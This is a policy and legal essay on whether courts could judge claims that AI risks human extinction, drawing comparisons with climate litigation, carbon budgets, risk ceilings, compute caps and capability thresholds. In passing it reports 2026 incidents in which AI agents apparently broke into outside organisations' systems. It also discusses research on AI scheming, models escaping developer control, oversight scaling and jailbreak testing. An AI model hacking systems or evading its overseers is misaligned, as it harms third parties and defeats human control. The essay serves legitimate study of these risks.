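Some well-qualified people think the risk of extinction is close to zero. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed the fear as nonsense. He argued that language models were too limited to be dangerous, which has become harder to maintain, and that engineers will build systems whose goals and safeguards keep them under control. Rapid progress does not refute the second argument. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power over the world, and that companies, regulators and ordinary security measures will limit what AI does long after it becomes capable of more.

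Researchers also dispute what the laboratory experiments prove. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human intentions into their animals' behaviour, and often lacked proper controls. The comparison is a useful warning about experiments in which researchers tell a model to pursue a goal above all else and then report that it did. This criticism applies less to the 2026 incidents, because nobody seems to have staged them.

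But the incidents alone do not establish a claimant's case that AI threatens human extinction. An AI that wiped out humanity would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time, obtain the means to kill or disable billions of people, and defeat everybody who tried to stop it. Breaking into a library's website shows very little about whether an AI would or could do this. People who fear extinction reply that the missing abilities are improving quickly, and that early failures of control are what one would expect to see before a catastrophe. That seems a good reason to investigate and take precautions, but it does not establish how likely extinction is.

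### How judges would screen this evidence

American federal judges decide whether an expert may testify. Since *Daubert* (1993), they have asked whether other people can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong and whether the field accepts it. Controlled experiments on models could pass. A personal estimate of extinction risk would struggle on every count except perhaps acceptance, because nobody knows how often such estimates are wrong. In *Joiner* (1997), experts had linked a worker's lung cancer to chemicals, relying partly on studies in which infant mice received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because it thought the gap between the data and the opinion was too great. Developers would make the same objection to an expert who predicted human extinction on the basis of a hacked website.

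The San Francisco plaintiffs face California's version of this rule, from *Sargon* (2012). A small dental implant company had sued a university over a botched clinical trial, and its expert claimed that the company would otherwise have become a market leader and earned up to about a billion dollars. California's supreme court held that the trial judge could exclude that forecast as speculation. The plaintiffs would be wise to rely mainly on experts who can explain what went wrong in July, and to give forecasts of extinction a minor role.

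European courts exclude much less evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has no real equivalent of *Daubert*. It freely assesses whatever the parties submit and often gives weight to reports from international bodies. The judges would see both AI assessments but could still decide that they prove little. German civil courts often appoint their own experts, as the court in Hamm did in the Peruvian lake case, and in a case about AI the choice of experts might decide the result.

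American courts normally refuse to hear an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, but they make an exception when one party uses the other party's statement against it, so a plaintiff could use a developer's own words. Federal courts extend the exception to employees who speak about their own work, which probably covers Hubinger. California's rule is narrower and generally requires authority to speak for the company, which Amodei clearly has. The exception applies only against the speaker's own company, so a plaintiff could not rely on it to use Amodei's estimate against Google.

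A government can answer that it never made the claims in developers' warnings. It can also call its own experts, or cite METR's conclusion that the risk was low. The warnings are still useful against a government, but mainly as proof that it knew about a possible danger and should have investigated. The claimant would need independent evidence of the size of the danger, and the two international assessments do not give a figure.

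### Which legal tests the record could meet

The evidence of present harm could satisfy quite strict tests. If company logs confirm the break-ins, a court could find on the ordinary civil standard that they happened, and could treat a repetition as imminent. A claim based on the right to life would be stronger if it relied instead on the several documented deaths that the UN panel links to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. If a state knew that a particular group of vulnerable users was in danger, the test of real and immediate risk might require it to act. But the natural remedy in these cases would be an order for better security or safer chatbots, and developers could comply while continuing to build more capable models.

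The evidence that future systems could escape control would probably satisfy the more lenient tests. Serious scientists discuss a mechanism by which it could happen, experiments show parts of that mechanism, and incidents show weak containment. This should take the danger beyond the "purely hypothetical" risk that the precautionary principle excludes, and it could also meet the standard that the German court set in the collider case. But the claimant would very likely fail any test that requires the harm to be highly probable, and METR's conclusion about the July models would make it hard to call the danger immediate.

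To argue that AI risks human extinction, a claimant would do better to prove that control could fail and argue that the possible harm is grave enough to justify precautions, without asking the judge to adopt a percentage. A lawyer might point out that the UK Supreme Court accepted a 5 percent risk as real in *Rabone* and that 5 percent is also the median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers, but the match is a coincidence. In *Rabone* a psychiatric expert had assessed the danger to one patient on one day, while the researchers were guessing about the future of humanity, and half of them guessed lower.

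## How the carbon budget gave courts a number to enforce

Climate claimants could compare the carbon dioxide a government planned to allow with the amount left in its carbon budget, and ask a judge to act on the difference. They did not have to persuade the judge that a catastrophe had a particular probability.

### Why a temperature limit implies a fixed total

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the warming it causes depends on how much people have emitted in total and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The relationship is close to a straight line. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A temperature limit therefore implies a maximum for total carbon dioxide emissions. The carbon budget is how much of that total the world can still emit while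 keeping a stated chance of staying under the limit.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 degrees at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. A judge could follow their arithmetic. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 degrees over the decade from 2016 to 2025, and they expect gases and particles other than carbon dioxide to add another 0.10. That leaves 0.16 degrees for carbon dioxide. A thousand billion tonnes causes about 0.45 degrees of warming, so 0.16 degrees corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects use up about 7 billion more. (These rounded inputs leave slightly more than the published 130 billion.)

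The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November 2026, gives a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes of CO2. At the current rate of about 43 billion tonnes a year, the world would use up that budget by the end of 2030.

### Germany's share

No court can order the whole world to stay within a budget, so a claimant has to work out one country's share. The calculation that mattered in *Neubauer* comes from SRU's *Using the CO2 budget to meet the Paris climate targets* (2020). SRU is the German Advisory Council on the Environment, seven professors whom the federal government appoints to advise it. In rounded numbers, the calculation goes like this:

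1. The IPCC's 2018 special report gave the world about 800 billion tonnes from 2018 for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.75 degrees, the limit SRU chose.
2. SRU started counting in 2016, just after governments had adopted the Paris Agreement. Adding the roughly 80 billion tonnes that the world emitted in 2016 and 2017 makes 880 billion.
3. Germany had 1.1 percent of the world's population in 2016, and 1.1 percent of 880 billion is about 9.7 billion.
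4. Germany emitted about 3 billion tonnes between 2016 and 2019, which left it 6.7 billion from 2020.

The SRU called this budget a maximum. To stay within it by cutting emissions by the same amount every year, Germany would have to reach zero by 2038, twelve years before the government's target date.

The judges compared the 6.7-billion-tonne carbon budget with the emissions allowed by the Federal Climate Change Act. The Act's annual allowances up to 2030 added up to about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, of which about 88 percent was carbon dioxide. That meant about 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, leaving roughly half a billion for all the years after 2030. Germany would still be emitting at 45 percent of its 1990 level in 2030, and the judges thought the remainder would barely last another year. The allowances also left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation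 and shipping, so the true remainder was even smaller.

### What the German judges did with an uncertain number

In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the judges declined to treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a legal limit because they thought the figure was too uncertain to be an "exact numerical benchmark". The IPCC had warned that uncertainty about the climate's response to emissions could move the global budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, and doubts about past warming by another 250 billion. These margins are large compared with the whole budget, which the same IPCC report put at 420 billion tonnes for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The emissions allowed by the Act would also nearly use up the 6.7 billion tonnes but not exceed them. The judges therefore found no breach of the constitutional duty to protect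 the climate.

The judges then used the same figure to find that Germany had breached fundamental rights by ending its planning too early, though the figure was too imprecise to prove that the country was allowing too many emissions. The federal government had argued that the uncertainties were too large to draw conclusions from the estimates. The judges replied that the true budget could as easily be smaller than SRU's figure as larger, and that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm.

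Some complainants wanted the Bundesverfassungsgericht to enforce a much smaller national budget of 3.465 billion tonnes from 2020, which the Act's allowances would have exceeded by more than 2.5 billion. The court did not adopt this budget and took the temperature goal from parliament, since the Act named the Paris Agreement's range (well below 2 degrees and preferably 1.5) as its basis. It added that courts should not normally derive temperature limits or emission amounts from the constitution's broad wording. Parliament could change the goal, but it would have to do so openly and justify a weaker one.

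### A percentage that governments had already endorsed

In *Urgenda*, the Dutch judges enforced a percentage cut in emissions and never calculated a national budget in tonnes. In 2007 the IPCC had reported that industrialised countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees. Governments, including the Dutch, repeatedly endorsed that range at the annual UN climate conferences, including the one in Cancún in 2010. The Netherlands had planned a 30 percent cut until 2011, when it settled for its share of the European Union's 20 percent target.

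The Dutch state objected that the range applied to industrialised countries as a group, not to each one. The Supreme Court thought the state should have explained why the Netherlands, with its high emissions per person, could responsibly do less than the group, but had failed to do so. The judges upheld an order for a 25 percent cut because that was the bottom of the range. The government remained free to choose a larger cut, but it could not point to similar scientific and political support for a smaller one.

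This approach avoided the most disputed step in the German calculation, working out the country's fair share. The court did not have to do this for the Netherlands because the researchers behind the IPCC range had already compared several ways of dividing the effort between rich and poor countries. But the range applied only to 2020, and governments have not endorsed a new one for industrialised countries. At their 2023 conference they recognised a worldwide cut of 43 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, but a judge cannot determine from that figure alone how much any one country must do.

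Courts can also take the number from a government's own law. Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell's *Human Rights* includes orders to meet an existing target among the remedies courts have granted, and cites the French case *Notre Affaire à Tous*. France had adopted a carbon budget for 2015 to 2018 and exceeded it by 62 million tonnes. In October 2021 a Paris court ordered the state to make up, by the end of 2022, the 15 million tonnes that later reductions had not yet offset. The judges could calculate the excess by subtraction only because France had set itself a budget.

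### A duty to produce a number

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted Switzerland for not setting itself a carbon budget. The judges said a state should set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify what it may still emit until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. It should also set interim targets, keep them up to date and be able to show whether it is meeting them.

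The Swiss government argued that no established method existed for calculating a national budget. The Strasbourg judges agreed with the German court that a dispute about a country's right share does not make it impossible to determine one. They also cited an estimate that equal emissions per person would give Switzerland a budget of 440 million tonnes from 2020 for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5 degrees, and that the country would use this up by about 2033 even with its planned cuts.

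The court did not require Switzerland to adopt that estimate. This kind of ruling appeals to claimants because they can win by showing that the government has not done the calculation, without proving what the answer should be. However, the government then does the calculation itself and may choose generous assumptions, which the claimants might have to return to court to challenge.

### Four properties of the carbon budget

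A tonne of carbon dioxide from a German power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a Dutch lorry, so a judge can add up the emissions of a whole economy and compare the total with a limit.

Scientists also understand the relation between emissions and warming well enough to convert a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions. The German judges relied on this conversion when they tested the Climate Change Act, which limits annual emissions, against a temperature goal. The government's lawyers did not dispute that the conversion was possible in principle, but they did dispute that it was precise enough to be useful.

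Governments had agreed on a goal, so judges did not have to decide how much warming is too much. Courts probably needed this more than any other property of the carbon budget. The German judges tolerated an error margin of hundreds of billions of tonnes but were reluctant to choose a temperature limit themselves.

Finally, the carbon budget can be divided into national shares, so a court can assess one government's policy without controlling any other's. The budget is harder to divide among companies than among countries, as Milieudefensie found when it sued Shell.

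### The political choices inside the number

Dividing the budget by population is only one of several defensible methods. Germany produces about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, nearly double its share of the population. If SRU had divided the same 880 billion tonnes by current emissions, Germany would have had more than 14 billion tonnes left from 2020, twice as much as under the population method. Poorer countries reasonably object that dividing by current emissions rewards the biggest polluters. A third method would give everyone alive today an equal share of all the carbon dioxide humanity can emit under the same limit, including past emissions. Germany's share would be about 33 billion tonnes, but it has already emitted more than 90 billion, so it would have nothing left.

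The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that the constitution does not prescribe a formula for Germany's share of the carbon budget. But it said that Germany may not choose that share arbitrarily, and that the share must encourage other countries to trust Germany to do its part. This rules out obviously selfish methods but allows a wide range of others.

The global budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 degrees, and 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. The temperature limit matters even more. For a 50 percent chance, Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 degrees, 525 billion for 1.7 and 1,055 billion for 2. A government that wanted a lenient target could choose 2 degrees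 and a 50 percent chance of exceeding it without misstating the science. The Paris Agreement would not clearly forbid those odds, because it gives a temperature range but no probability.

A target can also reflect an older goal that governments have since replaced. NewClimate Institute's *Zwei neue Klimaschutzziele für Deutschland* (2020) pointed out that Germany had chosen its 55 percent target for 2030 when the agreed limit on warming was still 2 degrees and governments expected world emissions to level off. The judges in *Neubauer* also suspected that the target had been designed for 2 degrees.

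Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of the agreed 1.5-degree goal "inevitable". Once the world has exceeded its carbon budget, the same arithmetic gives a carbon debt, and getting back under the limit requires removing more carbon dioxide than people emit. Forster and colleagues caution that after a large overshoot, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may not undo the warming caused by emitting a tonne.

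A government could argue that it is no longer fair to judge its conduct by a limit nobody can meet. That argument has some force against a strict 1.5-degree budget, but courts have reasons to resist it. The International Court of Justice treated 1.5 degrees as the primary agreed goal in its 2025 opinion, and Germany's Constitutional Court said in *Neubauer* that only strict conditions, such as the need to protect fundamental rights, could justify exceeding the critical temperature. The German court may soon have to apply that reasoning to a nearly exhausted budget. SRU calculated in *Wie viel CO2 darf Deutschland maximal noch ausstoßen?* (2022) that Germany's fair budget would run out in 2031 for 1.5 degrees and in 2040 for 1.75. In July 2025 the court invited SRU to comment in a new group of constitutional complaints.

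## Whether AI risk can be given a measurable limit

The carbon budget gave judges a unit they could add up, a known relation between that unit and the harm, a goal that governments had agreed on, and a way to divide the total among countries. A plaintiff suing over catastrophic AI risk could propose a limit on the probability of disaster, on the computing power used to train a model, or on a model's capabilities. If none of these works, the plaintiff could argue that a government must at least assess the danger and justify its response.

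### A ceiling on probability

Regulators of nuclear plants and chemical works already use limits on the probability of harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces in Britain, sorts risks of death into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets the tolerable limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Risks below 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, people may have to tolerate a risk in return for benefits such as electricity, but whoever creates it must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation bases its decisions on the same scheme.

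If everyone dies, each person dies, so the probability of human extinction is also each person's risk of dying that way. Fortune (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Taking exactly 10 percent, and assuming that the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent. That is roughly 100 times the British limit. The same calculation for lower estimates, including the two medians that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022, gives very different answers:

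| Estimated chance of extinction from AI | Chance per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 105 times the limit |
| 1% in ten years | 0.10% | 10 times the limit |
| 0.1% in ten years | 0.01% | at the limit |
| 3% by 2100 (AI specialists) | 0.039% | 4 times the limit |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | half the limit |

A claimant could therefore win this comparison even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, but not if it were several hundred times too high. The specialists' and superforecasters' estimates fell on opposite sides of the limit.

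Even the lowest figure in the table would help her under the British scheme. A risk of 0.005 percent a year is about 50 times what HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so developers would have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is also lenient by the standards of ordinary industry. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from a gas explosion, gas fire or carbon monoxide poisoning in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million.

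But the individual limit does not account for how many people die at once. HSE has a separate guideline for accidents with many deaths, under which a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 people or more exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Engineers often extend this guideline to larger accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit. Nobody could show that a powerful new technology met it. HSE never meant the guideline for this purpose, and warns that it may not suit even dam failures.

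A court would have to choose between these limits, and it would have little reason to adopt either. HSE calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern usually forces an industry to do better. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets even for the hazards they were designed for. In the Peruvian lake case, the German judges refused to apply Germany's flood-planning standard to a private dispute.

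No government has said what probability of an AI catastrophe it would accept. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk with figures for the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other San Francisco plaintiffs call the developers' own estimates of the odds "intolerably high", but the introduction doesn't specify what odds would be tolerable.

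It is easier to argue that 10 percent is too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge with a family in the back, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Developers would answer that AI offers much larger benefits, such as cures for diseases that are killing people now. That is a fair answer, but the taxi driver asks his passengers first, and the people exposed to the risk from AI have not been asked.

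### Where the probability would come from

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by listing the combinations of failures that could cause one and working out how likely each combination is. They know from long experience how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. Even so, the results can be unreliable. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary of its best-known risk study. AI developers have no comparable list of the ways a model could escape control, and no measured failure rates for most of the items that would be on it.

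In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on the companies building superintelligence to calculate the probability of losing control over it, and said that it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer, he also wants several companies to agree on a standard method, because he thinks a shared result would create political pressure. He calculated the probability for a highly advanced system at 90 percent.

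Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant. It is named for the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the first nuclear test in 1945 only after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, while newspapers that covered Tegmark's proposal gave one in three million. The physicists who studied the question at least had a theory to work from, and they calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

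Tegmark and his co-authors measured how often a weaker model could successfully supervise a stronger one in games such as debates, and projected the results to more capable systems. The projected success rate depends heavily on how much more capable the future system is than its supervisor, which nobody can measure in advance. They also point out that the risk may recur. If a developer hands work over to a new generation of models every six months, with a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, the chance of disaster over ten years (20 handovers) is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

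Requiring AI developers to calculate and publish an estimate of the risk would be of some help to a claimant, who could use a high estimate as an admission or have other experts challenge the assumptions behind a low one. But two honest developers could report 1 percent and 50 percent without either making an arithmetic error.

### Toby Ord's risk budget

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a limit that looks more like a carbon budget. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity should limit the total existential risk it runs over its whole future. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would survive another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 90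 percent. Ord therefore treats risk as a non-renewable resource that each generation should use sparingly.

A good objection to a yearly ceiling is that risk accumulates. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the British limit, adds up to about 1 percent over a century and 63 percent over ten thousand years. A government could stay within the limit every year and still make extinction likely in the long run.

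As a legal standard, however, the risk budget is flawed because a judge could not establish how much of it a country had used. For a carbon budget, scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide people have emitted, but a generation that ran a 10 percent risk of extinction and survived looks the same as one that ran no risk. The judge would also have to decide how much of the risk budget to reserve for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate for AI, a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe within a century, would alone use up all the risk in his example.

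### Caps on training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding these runs.

Legislators already use training compute to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, assess the model's dangers and reduce them. California's law covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold. A claimant could cite the thresholds as evidence that legislators consider large models more dangerous, but could hardly argue that a government violates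 the right to life merely by allowing a training run that its own legislation permits.

Several draft treaties would turn the threshold into a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed one, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have published a detailed version. Their version would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes a ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

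A compute cap would be easier to apply across countries than a carbon budget, because every country could use the same cap for each training run. No court would have to work out a fair national share, as the SRU did for Germany. But the risk from compute does not add up the way emissions do, because a thousand small models are probably much less dangerous than one model trained with a thousand times as much compute as each of them.

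No one knows how much compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit this and say they chose a low cap because setting it too high could be disastrous. Two models that anyone could download in 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had already exceeded that cap by a factor of four or five. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists suggested thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include post-training and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

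Any cap would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then match one that needs about 180 times as much today. A cap that was cautious at the start of a lawsuit could therefore be too loose by the final appeal. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but that research is far harder to measure than chips.

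States have agreed to numerical limits on technology before without solving this problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns. The limits were precise, but several countries violated the treaty in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice that it was leaving. Finke finds that conditions that reflect the real danger more accurately are generally harder for others to verify. Compute limits are easier to verify but reflect the danger less accurately.

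### Capability thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger. A developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits not to go further without certain safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold for models that could produce a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halt further development if a model reached that threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A judge could decide whether a model had reached the threshold without estimating the probability of extinction.

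However, OpenAI set this limit itself and could change it. The same document allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This makes commercial sense, but the Dutch Supreme Court required the opposite in *Urgenda*, where the state could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions.

Public rules still largely let developers set their own limits on AI risk. Signatories to the EU code of practice must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including loss of control, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, although the Commission can question their choices. In California, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set their thresholds, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. A claimant could use these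 rules against a developer that broke its own commitments, but they would not help much against one that had set a lenient threshold.

Testing can also be inconclusive. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten test questions. None succeeded on all ten, but several people did within five days when the organisers opened the challenge to the public. Developers and outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

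Scientists have proposed red lines that would not depend on the developers. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations called on governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. Common proposals would forbid models that copy themselves without permission or help build weapons of mass destruction. Finke regards capability limits as promising in principle but notes that nobody has defined them well enough to stop a determined developer from getting around them. People also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to forbid.

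A red line for what a system does would be easier to enforce than one for what it could do. Two of the five practices in the San Francisco complaint are defined by what a model does, or come close to it: releasing models that hack other people's computers, and releasing models that may escape their developers' control. A court can use logs to establish whether a model broke into a library, but only after the break-in, and a model that has never hacked anyone may still be dangerous. It can also be unclear whether existing law covers what a model did. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies.

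Capability thresholds come closer to having a known relation to harm than to having any of the carbon budget's other three properties. They could also apply equally in every country. But they have no unit that can be added up, since nobody can say that a model is halfway to escaping control. Governments also have not agreed on where to set the thresholds.

### Duties to assess, publish and justify

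A claimant who cannot name a limit could instead challenge how the government made its decision. The government would have to assess the danger, publish its findings, obtain independent review and explain why its measures are adequate. Courts have enforced duties of this kind for decades, including under human rights law.

In *Giacomelli v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated a woman's right to respect for her home and family life. She lived 30 metres from a plant that treated hazardous industrial waste, and the authorities had let it operate for years without the environmental assessment that Italian law required. The judges relied on the missing assessment and on the authorities' failure to act after their own officials had found the plant in breach of the rules. They did not need to determine what concentration of chemicals in the air would have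 been too high.

The court applied the same idea to climate change in *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025), about licences to search for oil in the Barents Sea. It said that before a state authorises oil production, it must assess the climate effects in good faith and on the best available science, including the emissions from burning the oil, and must let the public comment while the decision is still open. A claimant in an AI case could ask for a very similar process before a large training run. But Norway won, because it could still carry out the full assessment before anyone extracted oil. A government sued over AI would probably also argue that its assessment was still to come, but its argument would be weaker, since no European state has to approve a training run at any later stage.

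Florida's motion against OpenAI asks for what Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls "third-party guardrails," a condition that specifies who must check new models but gives no figure for how safe they have to be. A judge could easily verify that an outsider had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards, but would have more trouble deciding whether the outsider was independent enough or what to do if the review were superficial.

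A government can meet these duties by assessing a danger thoroughly and publishing the result, and still let the dangerous activity continue. The US Supreme Court said in 1989 that the main American statute on environmental assessment forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. European judges are somewhat stricter because they also ask whether the outcome strikes a fair balance between the people at risk and everyone else, but they rarely overturn a decision that a government has reached carefully.

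A process can still lead to a limit later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no binding cuts and mainly committed states to studying the problem. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set numerical limits on the chemicals responsible. Finke suggests a similar sequence for AI, except that restrictions would apply from the start. States would limit training compute for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The comparison is encouraging, but chemists could measure how much ozone a chemical destroys, and AI researchers may not have a comparable measure in five years.

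### Whether a missing number is fatal

The case against an AI claimant is that process duties worked in the climate cases only because they concerned something measurable. The Strasbourg judges could fault Switzerland for not quantifying its emissions because researchers knew how to do it and could expose a dishonest answer. A government ordered to quantify the risk of extinction from AI could only guess, and the court would have no basis for rejecting that guess or the policy built on it. Milieudefensie had far better science and still could not get a specific emissions cut imposed on Shell.

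A measurable limit also matters in principle, because parliaments decide how much danger to accept in exchange for benefits, as when they set a speed limit. A judge who enforces a number the government has endorsed is holding the government to its own decision. Without such a number, the judge would have to decide how much AI risk is too much. The German judges in *Neubauer* refused to make that kind of choice about temperature.

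But courts found breaches of the right to life before carbon budgets were widely known, and they did so without a numerical limit. In the Istanbul rubbish tip case, nobody calculated an acceptable risk of a methane explosion. In *Budayeva*, the Russian mudslide case, an earlier slide had damaged a dam that protected the town of Tyrnauz. A state research institute asked the authorities to repair the dam and set up observation posts to warn residents of further slides. The authorities did neither, and at least eight people died. The judges compared what officials had been told to do with what they had done, and found no excuse for the difference.

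Safety regulators mostly work in the same way. HSE's scheme covers risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. HSE first checks whether a company follows recognised good practice, such as official codes and technical standards, whatever the estimated risk. If the likelihood of an accident is highly uncertain, HSE assumes one will happen and looks at the consequences. It considers banning an activity if nobody can find reliable control measures.

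British regulators banned the dye ingredient 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it causes cancer and readily turns into a vapour that workers breathe in. A claimant could argue that frontier AI should be treated the same way, since the UN's scientific panel has said that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The comparison is imperfect because dye makers could switch to safer ingredients at modest cost, while an AI developer who wants a more capable model has no such substitute.

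So a claimant does not need a number if she can point to a specific precaution that the government knew about and neglected. Better monitoring may be one such precaution. OpenAI allegedly took days to notice the break-in of July 2026, and a government that had been warned about weak monitoring but required nothing would be in much the same position as the officials in Tyrnauz. Independent testing before dangerous training runs is a weaker example, because experts agree less on what the tests should cover.

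This gives an AI claimant a narrower case than the climate claimants had. The judges in *Urgenda* could hold that the Netherlands as a whole was doing too little because they could compare its total effort with a figure. An AI claimant could show that a government had failed to require monitoring, and would probably win on that point, but the government could still let developers build models that no amount of monitoring would make safe. To prove that a country's whole AI policy allows too much risk, she would need an agreed limit.

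## What order to ask for and whether it would reduce the danger

A claimant who proves that a government has neglected a danger still has to say what the judge should order. *From Litigation to Implementation* (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, 2025) sorts the orders that climate claimants have won into four kinds: orders to carry out existing laws, to set new targets, to create bodies that monitor the government, and to give affected people a hearing. A claimant in an AI case could ask for similar orders of all four kinds. But courts in the climate cases mostly dealt with existing government policies, and few governments have a policy on catastrophic AI risk.

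### From a declaration to a halt

The mildest order is a declaration that the state has breached a right, which is roughly what the association of older Swiss women won in Strasbourg. According to International IDEA's case summary, *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, Switzerland paid the association's €80,000 in costs on time, but then defended its climate policy by citing laws that parliament had passed before the judgment. The Committee of Ministers asked for another report in 2026, and Averchenkova was still sending the committee advice that August (*National climate advisory bodies*, 2026), more than two years after the judgment. A declaration about AI would give a judge little to check, so it would mainly help officials who already wanted to do more.

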